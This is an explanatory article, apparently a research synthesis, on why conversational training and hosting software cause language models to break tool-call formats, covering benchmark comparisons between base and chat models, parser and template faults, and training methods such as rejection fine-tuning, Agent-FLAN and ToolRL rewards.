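| Moonshot AI | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

All of Groq's calls matched the schema, but Groq often differed from Moonshot on when to make a call. A test that checked only the calls it received would have missed this difference.

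Some disagreement is normal because the model's output is partly random. When Moonshot compared repeated runs of its own service, agreement averaged only 84%, so the verifier accepts any score above 80%. After the fixes, vLLM scored 83.6%, so it was making calls on about the right requests. The remaining gap was in the schema errors.

Six of the 14 outside deployments had schema accuracies between 72% and 76%. Their errors may have had a common cause, perhaps the missing safeguard against unavailable tools, but Moonshot doesn't break them down by type. Moonshot also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it uses its own paid service as the standard. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* lets other people run the test, but it uses the same standard.

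Hosts differ in more than their templates and parsers. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI traces many reports of odd benchmark scores to wrong settings for temperature and other sampling parameters. Its newer verifier therefore checks these settings before running any benchmark. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120b and found scores from 80.5% to 86.2% on HumanEval+, a programming test that doesn't depend on function calls. Hosts may also run the weights at lower numerical precision, which a better parser can't fix.

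### How to find the fault

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 reported bugs that depended both on what a model wrote and on how the agent software handled it. Users often wanted safeguards in the software, while its developers sometimes blamed the model. In 108 of the cases, the software gave a wrong result with no error message.

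1. Inspect the raw output. Send a request that clearly needs a tool, and look for a call in both `content` and `tool_calls`, or in the raw tokens if the server provides them. A call in the text but not in `tool_calls` points to the parser. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* describes searching both places in more than 200 requests and finding no calls in either, which ruled out a parser that had missed them.
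2. Compare the prompts. Apply the developer's reference template outside the server and compare the result with what the model actually received, including spaces, earlier calls and the last few tokens. For Kimi K2, sending a prompt prepared this way to vLLM resolved most of the failures. The reference can be wrong too: *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's report on Hugging Face, lists differences between the published gpt-oss template and OpenAI's own specification.
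3. Use the developer's endpoint. Send it the same requests with the same settings, several times. If the failure persists, the model is the likely cause. If it disappears, the difference may lie in the host's software, its copy of the weights, or a safeguard that only the developer's service has.

Rewriting the instructions before checking the template and parser can waste time. When Wang and Sang required the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model to use tools, the parser still found no calls, and the model solved 15 of 100 problems, down from 31.

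Repairing the software doesn't always get a model to call tools. In the *IntentKV* tests, SGLang gave tool calls long identifiers, but Mistral's software accepted only identifiers of nine characters, so every conversation with a tool call failed on the second turn. Even after the researchers fixed this, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B made no calls on long research questions. It did call a tool for a short factual question in a separate test, so it could produce the format.

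### Older results from generic prompts

Many older benchmarks described the call format in a generic prompt and ignored any format the model had learned in training. Schwartz notes that BFCL appeared to do this for some versions of Llama.

Neither LLaMA-2-chat nor Vicuna had a trained call format, so a parser for the wrong format can't have caused their added sentences or backslashes. A wrong chat template could still have made their replies worse.

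The problem is more serious for models trained to call tools. The low format scores of ToolLLaMA on Seal-Tools and of Watt-tool-8B show how poorly these models adapted to an unfamiliar format, but not how well they write calls in the format they were trained on.

Researchers can recheck such results if they kept the raw replies. Wang and Sang used a simple program to extract any JSON from 100 stored replies that had scored zero on BFCL. It recovered calls from 97, and 92 passed the official checker. If only the scores survive, researchers can't tell whether the model wrote no calls or the parser couldn't read them.

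## Why conversational training leads models away from the format

When the template and parser work correctly, the remaining format failures come from the model. There are three main explanations for how conversational training could cause them, and more than one could be true:

- Imitation: the model copies surface habits from its training conversations, such as closing remarks and Markdown. Its faults should then match its data.
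- Human preferences: RLHF rewards replies that please a reader, who doesn't mind a friendly sentence after a JSON object. Models with RLHF should then do worse than models with supervised fine-tuning alone.
- Lack of practice: the model has seen too little output that a program has to read. Adding such output to the training should then help, even if the conversations stay.

### How "Please" can beat the end of the turn

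In ToolEyes, LLaMA-2-chat-13B wrote the correct arguments, `{"q": "Minecraft"}`, and then added "Please provide the result." The mistake was at the token after the closing brace. The probabilities below are invented to show how this could happen. Both models have ReAct examples in the prompt.

| Next token (invented probabilities) | Base model | Chat-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Line break, leading to "Observation:" | 0.80 | 0.15 |
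| End of turn | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "Please" | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| All others | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The base model continues the pattern in the prompt. It doesn't end its turn after the function call, but software like LangChain stops it at "Observation:", so the call stays intact. The chat model has learned to end its turns, but its training conversations probably contained few replies that ended with a closing brace, because an assistant usually explains its code or says something else to the user after writing it.

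If the software always picks the most likely token, this chat model adds the sentence every time, even though the two options are close. Random sampling doesn't necessarily help. Ye and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales the results, changing 0.40 and 0.35 to about 0.60 and 0.38. They also set top-p to 0.5, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach half of the total probability. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, "Please" alone exceeds half, so the model can't end its turn there.

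A small change in probabilities can therefore turn an occasional fault into a constant one. This might be why some models in ToolEyes added sentences in most of their turns, but this is a guess because Ye and colleagues don't report token probabilities.

### Habits copied from conversations

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied which tokens chat training changes. They had LLaMA-2-chat-7B answer 1,000 requests, then gave its base model the same preceding text at each position and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time.

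They call a token shifted if the base model ranked it below third. Across three pairs of models, including Llama 2 and Vicuna-1.5-7B, they found that only 5–7% of tokens were shifted. (The average above implies nearly 8% for LLaMA-2-chat.) Many of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "glad" and "Please". Another was the start of "Remember", which introduces a reminder at the end of a reply.

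This fits the idea that chat training teaches a manner of speaking. However, the differences were largest at the start of a reply and faded quickly, while the damaging sentences in ToolEyes came at the end.

One possible reason is that the base model was continuing the chat model's own text. Once a reply has opened with "Sure! I can help you with that", as the Minecraft reply did, a base model may also predict a polite ending. Chat tuning could then affect the last sentence by changing only the predictions for the first few tokens. The 1,000 requests were ordinary questions, so the results don't show what happens after the closing brace of a function call.

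Base models can pick up the same conversational style from a prompt. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation, the Llama 2 70B base model matched or beat LLaMA-2-chat-70B when given a system prompt and three examples written in an assistant's style. But in ToolEyes, five ReAct examples didn't stop LLaMA-2-chat from adding sentences. Fine-tuning seems to make a style harder to override.

An experiment from before ChatGPT shows an extreme case of this. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, the model gave one of those two answers to 90% of trivia questions, even with a worked example in the prompt. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of requests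 to translate English into German.

Wang, Si and colleagues also found that the model learned the format before the task. They made a copy of the dataset with shuffled labels, so that the model could learn the format from it but nothing about the sentences. They then compared the gradients from the two datasets, meaning the directions in which a training step moves the model's weights. At the start of training, the gradients were almost identical, with a cosine similarity near 1. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. They call the result format specialisation.

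Conversations are far more varied than a list of "True" and "False", so chat training should have a weaker effect. The amount of pre-training also matters. *Amuro and Char* (2024) fine-tuned versions of OLMo saved at different points in its pre-training, and varied the prompt format. Matching the format of the fine-tuning data was crucial for the early versions, which hadn't yet developed the ability to follow instructions. Llama 2 had finished its pre-training, so it should have depended less on matching the format than those early versions did.

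The best evidence that models imitate their tuning data comes from Vicuna's backslashes and CodeLLaMA-Instruct's `[PYTHON]` tags. The base models never produced either, and both have a likely source in the tuning data. There is no such evidence for added sentences, and nobody seems to have removed the closing remarks from a set of conversations and trained the same model again.

### Whether RLHF rewards friendly sentences

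Annotators compared replies for LLaMA-2-chat on helpfulness and safety, and a sentence after a JSON object reduces neither. There is no obvious reason why a reward model trained on their choices would learn to penalise that sentence.

There is some evidence that such reward models are poor judges of function calls. *ToolRM* (2025) tested general-purpose reward models on 1,500 requests, each with a correct and an incorrect call, and found that they often missed important aspects of tool use. This doesn't show that they prefer added sentences. Reinforcement learning for function calls can also use a different kind of reward. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), for example, gives a reward of zero to any reply that can't be parsed.

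Vicuna offers a rough test, because it started from the same base models as LLaMA-2-chat but had no RLHF:

| Measure | LLaMA-2-chat-7B | Vicuna-1.5-7B | LLaMA-2-chat-13B | Vicuna-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEyes: turns with redundant sentences | 1,081 | 280 | 1,885 | 1,660 |
| MINT: turns per task without a required tag | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

At 7 billion parameters, Vicuna kept the format much better than LLaMA-2-chat in both tests, and Ye and colleagues report that its format score was 73.1% higher. At 13 billion, the advantage almost disappeared. If RLHF were the main cause of added sentences, Vicuna-13B should have written far fewer of them than LLaMA-2-chat-13B. On the Seal-Tools dataset, LLaMA-2-chat followed the format more often than Vicuna even at 7 billion parameters.

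The comparison also can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two families were trained on different conversations. A better test would compare Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after RLHF, but ToolEyes and MINT include only the finished chat models.

Training on human preferences doesn't have to make models worse at function calling. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used human annotations and preferences to teach Llama 3 to use tools. The annotators started with single turns, then moved on to dialogues and later to tasks with several steps. The effect of preferences on function calling probably depends on whether the people giving them ever see a tool call.

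### Base and chat models in MINT

MINT comes closest to a controlled test of chat training, because Wang and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same prompts and worked examples. The table shows the share of the 586 tasks that each model solved within five turns, and the average number of turns per task in which the model used neither an "execute" nor a "solution" tag.

| Model | Success, base | Success, tuned | Turns without a tag, base | Turns without a tag, tuned |
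|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 14.5% | 11.9% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 26.4% | 17.9% | 0.14 | – |
| CodeLLaMA-7B | 4.3% | 8.7% | 2.71 | 0.30 |
| CodeLLaMA-13B | 18.4% | 14.5% | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 28.2% | 17.1% | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Lemur-70B | 26.3% | 37.0% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Wang and colleagues label the tuned LLaMA-2 models "RLHF", but these models had supervised fine-tuning first, so the table shows the combined effect.

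All three LLaMA-2 models solved fewer tasks after chat training. At 7 billion parameters, the chat version also left out the tags more often. At 13 billion, it left them out less often but still solved fewer tasks, so missing tags can't explain the whole decline. The same happened with CodeLLaMA-13B.

The results by type of task are more revealing:

| LLaMA-2 model | Reasoning, base → chat | Household tasks, base → chat | Programming, base → chat |
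|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.9% → 13.6% | 35.8% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| 13B | 3.5% → 19.6% | 50.0% → 3.7% | 5.2% → 2.2% |
| 70B | 18.7% → 20.2% | 59.0% → 21.6% | 12.5% → 8.8% |

Compared with the base model, the 13-billion-parameter chat version solved about 51 more reasoning problems but 62 fewer household tasks and 4 fewer programming problems. The gain nearly offset the losses, so its overall score fell by only 2.6 points.

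On those household tasks, the 13B chat model averaged 0.00 turns per task without the tags, but it still failed. The 7B chat model's missing tags must have caused some of its failures, but it solved no tasks even though about three-quarters of its turns had a tag.

The tag count misses some faults. If a model put "Please run this" inside an "execute" block, the code would fail but the turn would count as correctly formatted. MINT ignored sentences outside the tags, so the added sentences that ruined calls in ToolEyes had much less effect in MINT.

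Tuned models in the other families also did worse on household tasks. In all nine comparisons between a tuned model and its base, including the two with Vicuna models, the tuned model solved fewer of these tasks, though sometimes only slightly fewer. It solved more reasoning problems in seven of the nine.

Perhaps this is because reasoning problems resemble questions in ordinary conversation, while a household task requires a series of exact commands like those in the worked example, a pattern that a base model is good at continuing. Wang, Si and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. That would fit this explanation, but no one has tested the explanation on the MINT models.

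When Wang and colleagues allowed only one turn, all three LLaMA-2-chat models did better than their base models, but with three or more turns they did worse. Chat tuning seems to have made them better at answering immediately and worse at working through a series of tool results.

The difference remained when GPT-4 gave advice on each turn. LLaMA-2-chat-13B solved 9.7% of the household tasks, while its base model solved 60.5%. But Wang and colleagues say it is hard to conclude that RLHF hurts models in general.

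### Practice with machine-readable output

Lemur is the clearest exception to the pattern in MINT. Its base model is Llama 2 trained further on code-heavy text. *Lemur* (2023) lists the chat version's tuning data as conversations written by volunteers, conversations with ChatGPT, worked reasoning, and programming tasks with solutions. After this tuning, its success rate rose from 26.3% to 37.0%, with gains in both reasoning and programming. It still left out tags about as often as before, so the gain didn't come from following the format better.

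Wang and colleagues suggest that the ChatGPT conversations helped because they have several turns. Vicuna's results support this at 7 billion parameters, where it scored 12.6% and the base model 9.7%, but not at 13 billion, where it scored 8.4% and the base model 14.5%. Lemur's code and reasoning data may have mattered more, but nobody trained a version without them.

Code is also written for a program to read, so training on it might teach some of the same discipline as function calls. In Liu and colleagues' AgentBench, CodeLLaMA-13B scored 43.8 on web shopping, which follows a fairly fixed procedure, while LLaMA-2-chat-13B scored 25.3. In the card game, however, CodeLLaMA-13B scored 0.0 and LLaMA-2-chat-13B scored 26.4. Liu and colleagues think training on code may help models follow procedures but somewhat weaken their general thinking.

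Training on tool use had a large effect in ToolEyes. The second version of ToolLLaMA-2-7B scored 56.30 overall, against 38.76 for Vicuna-7B and 13.59 for LLaMA-2-chat-7B, even though only the chat models were given worked examples. But the first version of ToolLLaMA scored 41.61, less than three points above Vicuna. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to better training data for the model's thoughts, so training on many function calls is not enough for a high score.

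*Exploring Autonomous Agents through the Lens of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, also attributes the limited tool use of open models such as LLaMA to instruction tuning that focused on basic language tasks.

Touvron and colleagues report that tool use can "spontaneously emerge from alignment" without any training on tools. This is compatible with conversational training leading models away from the call format, because a model can understand what a calculator is for and still put a sentence after its arguments. Their one successful example is little evidence of how often a strict parser would reject the model's output. They also don't show how the base model responds to the same request, so the ability may have been there before alignment.

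### Do larger chat models do worse?

Ye and colleagues conclude that larger chat models can be worse at using tools, because their conversational habits grow along with their abilities. These are the overall results from three benchmarks:

| Model | ToolEyes score | AgentBench score | MINT success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | 13.59 | 0.34 | 7.3% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | 17.98 | 0.77 | 11.9% |
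| LLaMA-2-chat-70B | 5.29 | 0.78 | 17.9% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 38.76 | 0.56 | 12.6% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 24.27 | 0.93 | 8.4% |

(AgentBench divides each score by the average of all 27 models in that environment, so an average model would score 1.)

In ToolEyes, LLaMA-2-chat improved between 7 and 13 billion parameters in all seven scenarios, but the 70B model had the lowest score in every scenario. In MINT, the 70B model was the best of the three. The difference probably comes from how the two benchmarks parse output. MINT marks the end of the code with a tag, so adding "Please provide the result." after it is harmless, while ToolEyes parses that sentence as part of the arguments. A larger model that adds more sentences would therefore score lower in ToolEyes even if it were no worse at solving problems.

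In AgentBench, the 13B and 70B models perform about equally overall. The larger one did better in four environments and worse in three, and its biggest loss was in web shopping, where its score fell from 25.3 to 5.6. Liu and colleagues were surprised and ran the tests again, with the same result. They suggest that the 70B model needed more pre-training, because it had seen the same 2 trillion tokens as the smaller one. MINT makes this explanation less convincing. The 70B base model solved 26.4% of its tasks and the 13B base model 14.5%, so the extra size clearly helped before chat training.

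In MINT, the chat versions scored below the base versions by 2.4 points at 7 billion parameters, 2.6 at 13 billion and 8.5 at 70 billion. This gives some support to Ye and colleagues' view that the habits grow with model size. But the smaller base models also had less success to lose. On household tasks, the 7B chat version lost all of the base version's successes, while the 70B chat version kept more than a third.

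The larger Vicuna model did worse than the smaller one in ToolEyes and MINT but better in AgentBench. Its backslashes may be part of the reason. In MINT, the whole decline came from the household tasks, which require Python function names such as `take_from`. On the other two task types, the 13B model did as well as the 7B model or slightly better.

AgentBench takes its household tasks from the same simulation but gives the model a list of actions at each turn. Vicuna-7B solved none of the 50 tasks and Vicuna-13B solved four. That difference is too small to prove much, but it is in the opposite direction. Vicuna-13B's largest gain over Vicuna-7B was in web shopping, where the score rose from 2.2 to 41.7.

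Two model families aren't enough to establish a rule about size. CodeLLaMA-Instruct's scores in MINT rose with model size, from 8.7% to 14.5% to 17.1%, even though the largest version was the one that kept writing `[PYTHON]`.

### What the model represents before it writes a call

More recent studies look at a model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it calculates the next token. These studies help distinguish a model that doesn't begin a call from one that begins it but can't write it correctly, two problems that look alike from outside.

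Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with the special token that opens a tool call. This is the same kind of comparison as in the "Please" example, but at the start of the reply. They took the average hidden state for requests where that token was likely and subtracted the average for requests where it was unlikely. They could then add the resulting direction to the model's hidden states as it wrote.

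Adding the direction at twice its normal strength raised the share of test questions for which Qwen3-4B called a tool from 7% to 82%, and the calls were well formed. On questions about obscure facts, its accuracy rose from 29% to 56% when it could search the web. The model could evidently already write a correct call but rarely started one. The same could be true of models that answer from memory when they should use a tool.

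Stronger steering damaged the format. At three times the normal strength, Qwen3-4B began to write malformed calls in one of the three test settings. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b also produced invalid tool names when steered too strongly. All five models in the study had already been tuned, so the study can't show whether chat training made them less inclined to call tools.

A model may decide very early to call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), simple classifiers detected this decision from the hidden states of reasoning models before the visible reasoning began. The written reasoning may then partly justify a choice the model has already made. If so, telling a model to think longer about whether it needs a tool might not change much.

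Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, did compare base models with tuned ones. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states from requests that needed it. They then matched each new request to the tool with the closest average, and checked this match against the tool that the request needed according to the benchmark. The table also shows how often the models themselves named the right tool:

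| Model | Base model names the right tool | Right tool found in base model's hidden state | Tuned model names the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 61% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 82% | 90% |

A small text encoder given only the user's request identified the right tool 81% of the time. The base models' hidden state may therefore reflect only what the request is about, so it does not establish that the models could choose the right tool and lacked only the format.

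Wu, Wang and colleagues also tried starting the JSON answer for the base models, so they had to supply only the name. This raised Qwen 3 4B from 58% to 80% but did not help Gemma 3 4B, which went from 2.0% to 1.3%, so starting the JSON was not Gemma's only problem.

In these newer families, the tuned models are far better than their base models at naming tools, which is the opposite of what we would expect if conversational training simply made models worse at calling tools. Meta trained Llama 3 on tool calls as well as conversation, so its result supports the explanation that earlier chat models lacked practice with tool calls. However, the test scored only the tool's name, so it doesn't show how often the rest of the call was valid.

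Training on tool use can also make models favour certain tool names. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, removed the list of tools from 300 requests and had six models write a call for each one ten times. On average, a model's most common tool name for a request appeared in 61–78% of its attempts. Some of this consistency is unsurprising, since `get_weather` is an obvious name for a weather tool, but it causes errors when the real tool has a different name.

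Qi, Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing the correct tool with an equivalent one under a different name. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then chose a wrong or non-existent tool in 50.4% of cases, up from 22.7%. Error rates for four stronger recent models also rose, from 3.9–8.6% to 19.6–31.4%.

Three published fine-tuning methods for reducing such errors lowered Llama's error rate from 22.7% to between 13.2% and 15.4% with the original tool names. With the replacement names, they raised it from 50.4% to between 54.6% and 58.9% and strengthened the model's preference for its usual names.

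## Training models to keep the format

If a model learns its format faults from training data, changing that data should help. Developers can remove faulty examples, add examples of correct tool use, and mix those with conversation. They can also reward the model for valid calls.

### Removing faults from the data

No one has tested the obvious remedy for Vicuna's backslashes, which is to convert the web pages properly and train again. The fault may also have spread to later models. For AgentTuning, Zeng and colleagues took about 60,000 conversations from a public copy of ShareGPT prepared for Vicuna. They describe how they selected the conversations but don't mention any step that would remove escaped underscores.

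Golubev and colleagues instead used rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful runs. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct attempt 7,249 programming tasks ten times each, with a worked example in the prompt, and kept the 6,548 runs (about 9%) whose code passed the tests.

A successful run can still contain malformed turns, because the model may break the format, receive an error message and try again. Golubev and colleagues excluded those turns from the loss:

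loss = − Σ m · log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here m is 0 for tokens in a turn that caused a format error and 1 for all other tokens the model wrote. The faulty turn and the error message stay in the model's context, so the model is trained to recover from the mistake but not to make it. The prompt no longer included the worked example at this stage, so the model also had to learn to do without it.

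| Share of problems solved | Original model | After rejection fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% | 20.5% | 39.0% |
| SWE-rebench, May | 14.5% | 22.5% | 35.0% |
| SWE-rebench, June | 14.6% | 21.0% | 31.7% |

Golubev and colleagues don't give a format-error rate for any of these stages. In the last stage, the reward was 1 if the code passed the tests, minus a penalty for long runs, with no component for format. But a malformed command wastes a turn, so the length penalty probably discouraged format errors too.

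During reinforcement learning, some developers discard runs that exceed the model's context limit. Golubev and colleagues found that the agent was often repeating itself in these runs. Discarding them means the agent never loses reward for looping, so it may loop more often.

### Fine-tuning on tool-use records

Fine-tuning on tool use is supervised fine-tuning in which the example responses contain tool calls. ToolLLaMA-2-7B's ToolEyes score rose from 41.61 in its first version to 56.30 in its second, an increase that Ye and colleagues attribute to better thoughts in the training examples.

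The second version improved most in understanding requests and planning. Among the types of task, its score rose most in text generation, from 49.33 to 72.90, and least in operating applications, from 39.81 to 46.49. Format is only one of five abilities in the overall score, so the 15-point difference is weak evidence that better records also produce cleaner calls.

Models trained this way can do poorly when the tools or the format change, as ToolLLaMA did on Seal-Tools. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee found a similar problem with different tools in FunctionGemma, a small Google model that they trained to control a phone. Google had already published a version specialised in seven kinds of phone action, and the researchers wanted to add fifteen more, including phone calls, text messages and screen brightness.

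They had a stronger model write about 9,500 example conversations. A program then checked that every call named a real function and included all required arguments with the right types, and it repaired or dropped the rest. Training used 90% of the examples and counted only the model's reply towards the loss. The table shows how often the whole output matched the reference answer, without constrained decoding:

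| Version of FunctionGemma | Fifteen new actions | Google's seven actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before specialisation | 29.3% | 58.8% |
| Google's specialist | 17.2% | 90.3% |
| Trained on the new actions | 76.5% | 60.2% |
| Trained on both | 76.5% | 82.3% |

Google's specialist did worse on the new actions than the original model it was trained from. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee suspect that it confidently calls functions it was trained on, such as `open_wifi_settings`, when the request needs a different one. Narrow training doesn't always hurt performance on other actions. The model trained only on the new actions did slightly better on Google's actions than the original model. Training on both sets avoided most of the loss, but the combined model was still eight points behind the specialist on Google's actions.

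### Mixing tool records with conversation

Zeng and colleagues tried to avoid narrow specialisation by mixing tool-use records with ordinary conversation. They collected runs in six environments, including online shopping, databases and household tasks, mostly with GPT-4 as the agent. It wrote a thought before each action, as in ReAct. They kept only runs with full marks, apart from a lower threshold for one difficult web task, which left 1,866. This filtering mattered. A 7B model trained on the unfiltered runs scored 1.34 on the same six kinds of task, and one trained on the filtered runs scored 1.96. (As in AgentBench, an average model would score 1.)

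Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-chat on a mixture in which the agent records had a weight of 0.2 and the ShareGPT conversations 0.8:

loss = − 0.2 × (average log p on agent records) − 0.8 × (average log p on conversations)

Again, only the model's own replies counted. To separate the effects of the two kinds of data, they also trained models on each alone. These are the 7B results:

| Further training of LLaMA-2-chat-7B | Six trained tasks | Six new agent tasks | General tests |
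|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Agent records only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Both | 1.96 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Training on agent records alone made the model much better at the tasks it had practised and much worse at everything else. Training on conversations alone produced almost all the improvement on new agent tasks. This counts somewhat against the idea that conversational training ruins tool use, and it fits Vicuna-7B's advantage over LLaMA-2-chat-7B in ToolEyes. The mixture clearly beat conversations alone on new tasks only at 70 billion parameters, by 1.40 to 0.98. All the mixed scores on new tasks may be slightly too high, because Zeng and colleagues chose the 0.2 weight by its results on those tasks.

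Zeng and colleagues also used fixed rules to classify the first error in each failed run on household, shopping and knowledge-graph tasks. Elementary errors, such as invalid actions and repeated output, became noticeably less common after training. They see this as support for their view that LLaMA-2-chat had lacked only training. But all three tasks were in the training data, so the model had practised those exact formats. On household tasks, the 7B model's success rate rose from 2% to 84% after training that included 336 household runs.

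### Learning the content as dialogue

*Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that ReAct records teach tool use poorly because a model quickly overfits the fixed labels and brackets and learns too little about which tool to choose and why.

As evidence, the paper reports that the loss on formatted data fell quickly to 0.04 while the content loss stayed high, at 0.54. These losses mean that the model gave the correct token an average probability of about 96% and 58%, respectively. However, the plot's caption describes a comparison between ReAct records from the collection behind ToolLLaMA and ordinary conversation from the Flan 2022 collection. If the caption is right, the low loss covers the thoughts and arguments in the ReAct records as well as the labels. It could simply mean that those records are repetitive, and it wouldn't show that the model learned their content badly.

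A second plot, which divides the training data by ability, supports the claim better. The loss fell fastest for following the format, then for choosing functions and filling in arguments, and slowest for reasoning. Wang, Si and colleagues had found a similar order in mT5, which learned the format of its task before the task itself.

Chen and colleagues therefore rewrote the ReAct records as dialogues. In their example, the original record contains a thought about finding papers on AI, the action `ArxivTool.search_paper`, and a JSON object with the search query. They split this into several turns of conversation and added short prompts for one piece of the call at a time. For the Paris question, the model might reply to one prompt with only the tool name, `get_current_temperature`, and to the next with the location.

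The inserted messages are user turns, so they don't contribute to the loss. The model is trained mostly on choosing tools and filling in values, with few labels and brackets. It must still produce a real call format when a program requires one, so Chen and colleagues kept 10% of the agent data in ReAct form and added 2,000 examples of requests for ReAct or JSON output. They mixed the agent data with an equal share of ShareGPT conversations.

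The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on T-Eval, a test of the separate steps of tool use, and on HotpotQA:

| Training data | Tokens | T-Eval | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct records | 19.2 million | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| Converted to dialogue | 37.3 million | 64.9 | 27.9 |
| Converted, with half the format examples | 28.4 million | 65.9 | 27.5 |
| Converted, with abilities reweighted | 18.1 million | 66.3 | 28.5 |

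The conversion raised the T-Eval score by 3.1 points but also nearly doubled the amount of text. The extra text can't explain all of the gain, because the reweighted mixture was smaller than the original and scored even higher. That mixture may have had an advantage, since Chen and colleagues used the same two tests to study which abilities mattered. Halving the format examples did little harm, which fits their view that a model needs only a few of them. The T-Eval totals don't show how many calls a parser would have rejected.

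### Tool formats in ordinary replies

A model trained on a tool format can also overuse it, writing "Thought:" before answering a simple question or calling a function when the user only wants to talk. Chen and colleagues built a test called Agent-H to measure this, using 1,845 samples from an open function-calling dataset. The prompts vary in whether they offer tools and whether the user's request needs one.

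When a plain reply is correct, a program searches the model's output for ReAct labels, such as "Thought:" and "Action:", and for phrases such as "I will use" and "I need to call". The Agent-H score is 100 minus the average of the two failure rates.

| Model | ReAct labels | Tool phrases | Agent-H | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, not tuned for agents | 21.7% | 21.0% | 78.7 | 27.4 |
| FireAct-7B | – | – | 40.4 | 9.3 |
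| AgentTuning, reproduced | 18.1% | 14.0% | 83.9 | 61.8 |
| Agent-FLAN without negative samples | 15.6% | 13.5% | 84.5 | 66.3 |
| Agent-FLAN | 9.9% | 11.9% | 89.1 | 66.0 |

(The failure rates in the fourth row give 85.5, not 84.5, and another table in the paper gives AgentTuning 84.5.)

FireAct-7B, an earlier model tuned for agent tasks, had by far the lowest score. Averaged over the two checks, it failed in about 60% of the cases that needed a plain reply. It was also worse than the untuned Llama 2 at using tools on T-Eval, so its tendency to write about tools brought no benefit there.

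Chen and colleagues call the problem severe in AgentTuning as well, but the AgentTuning model did better than the untuned one. Training on agent records therefore doesn't always make a model misuse the format. The test is rather crude. A helpful reply can contain "I will use", and a model that never called a tool could score 100, so the score means little without T-Eval results.

Chen and colleagues addressed the problem by adding negative samples, which show when not to call a tool. They took 761 requests from the tool-use data and had GPT-3.5-turbo answer them with no tools available. In one example, a request for cryptocurrency prices gets a reply that the model has no real-time data, along with suggested websites. They then added irrelevant tools to half of the prompts. The negative samples reduced the rate of ReAct labels from 15.6% to 9.9% and lowered the T-Eval score by only 0.3 points.

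Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *ToolRL*. They fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 400 tool-use examples and tested it on BFCL, which includes requests that none of the available tools can help with. The share of these requests for which the model correctly made no call fell from 62.66% to 8.11%.

Their table gives the same 8.11% for the 3B model and identical scores in five other columns, so one of the rows probably contains a copying error. Other results suggest that the figure belongs to the 7B model. When the 7B model answered questions with access to web search, the same fine-tuning raised its average from 1.42 to 3.71 searches per question and lowered its accuracy from 69.6% to 28.8%. The 3B model made fewer searches after fine-tuning. With 4,000 training examples instead of 400, the 7B model correctly made no function call in 72.32% of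 the BFCL cases, a higher rate than before fine-tuning.

### Rewarding valid calls

Reinforcement learning can penalise a model for its own bad replies, which supervised fine-tuning never does. Qian and colleagues gave models 4,000 requests with known correct calls and had them write four replies to each. Every reply had to contain a thought between one pair of tags, then a call, an answer for the user, or both, between other tags.

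A program scored each reply in two parts. The format reward was 1 if all the required fields appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and compared the tool names, argument names and values with the reference:

correctness = 6 × (points earned / points possible) − 3

The Paris call has four possible points: one for the tool's name, one for the argument names, and one for each of the two values. By this formula, some possible replies would receive these rewards:

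| Reply | Format | Correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Correct call, but no thought | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong tool with the correct arguments | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Correct tool, but `city` instead of `location` | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

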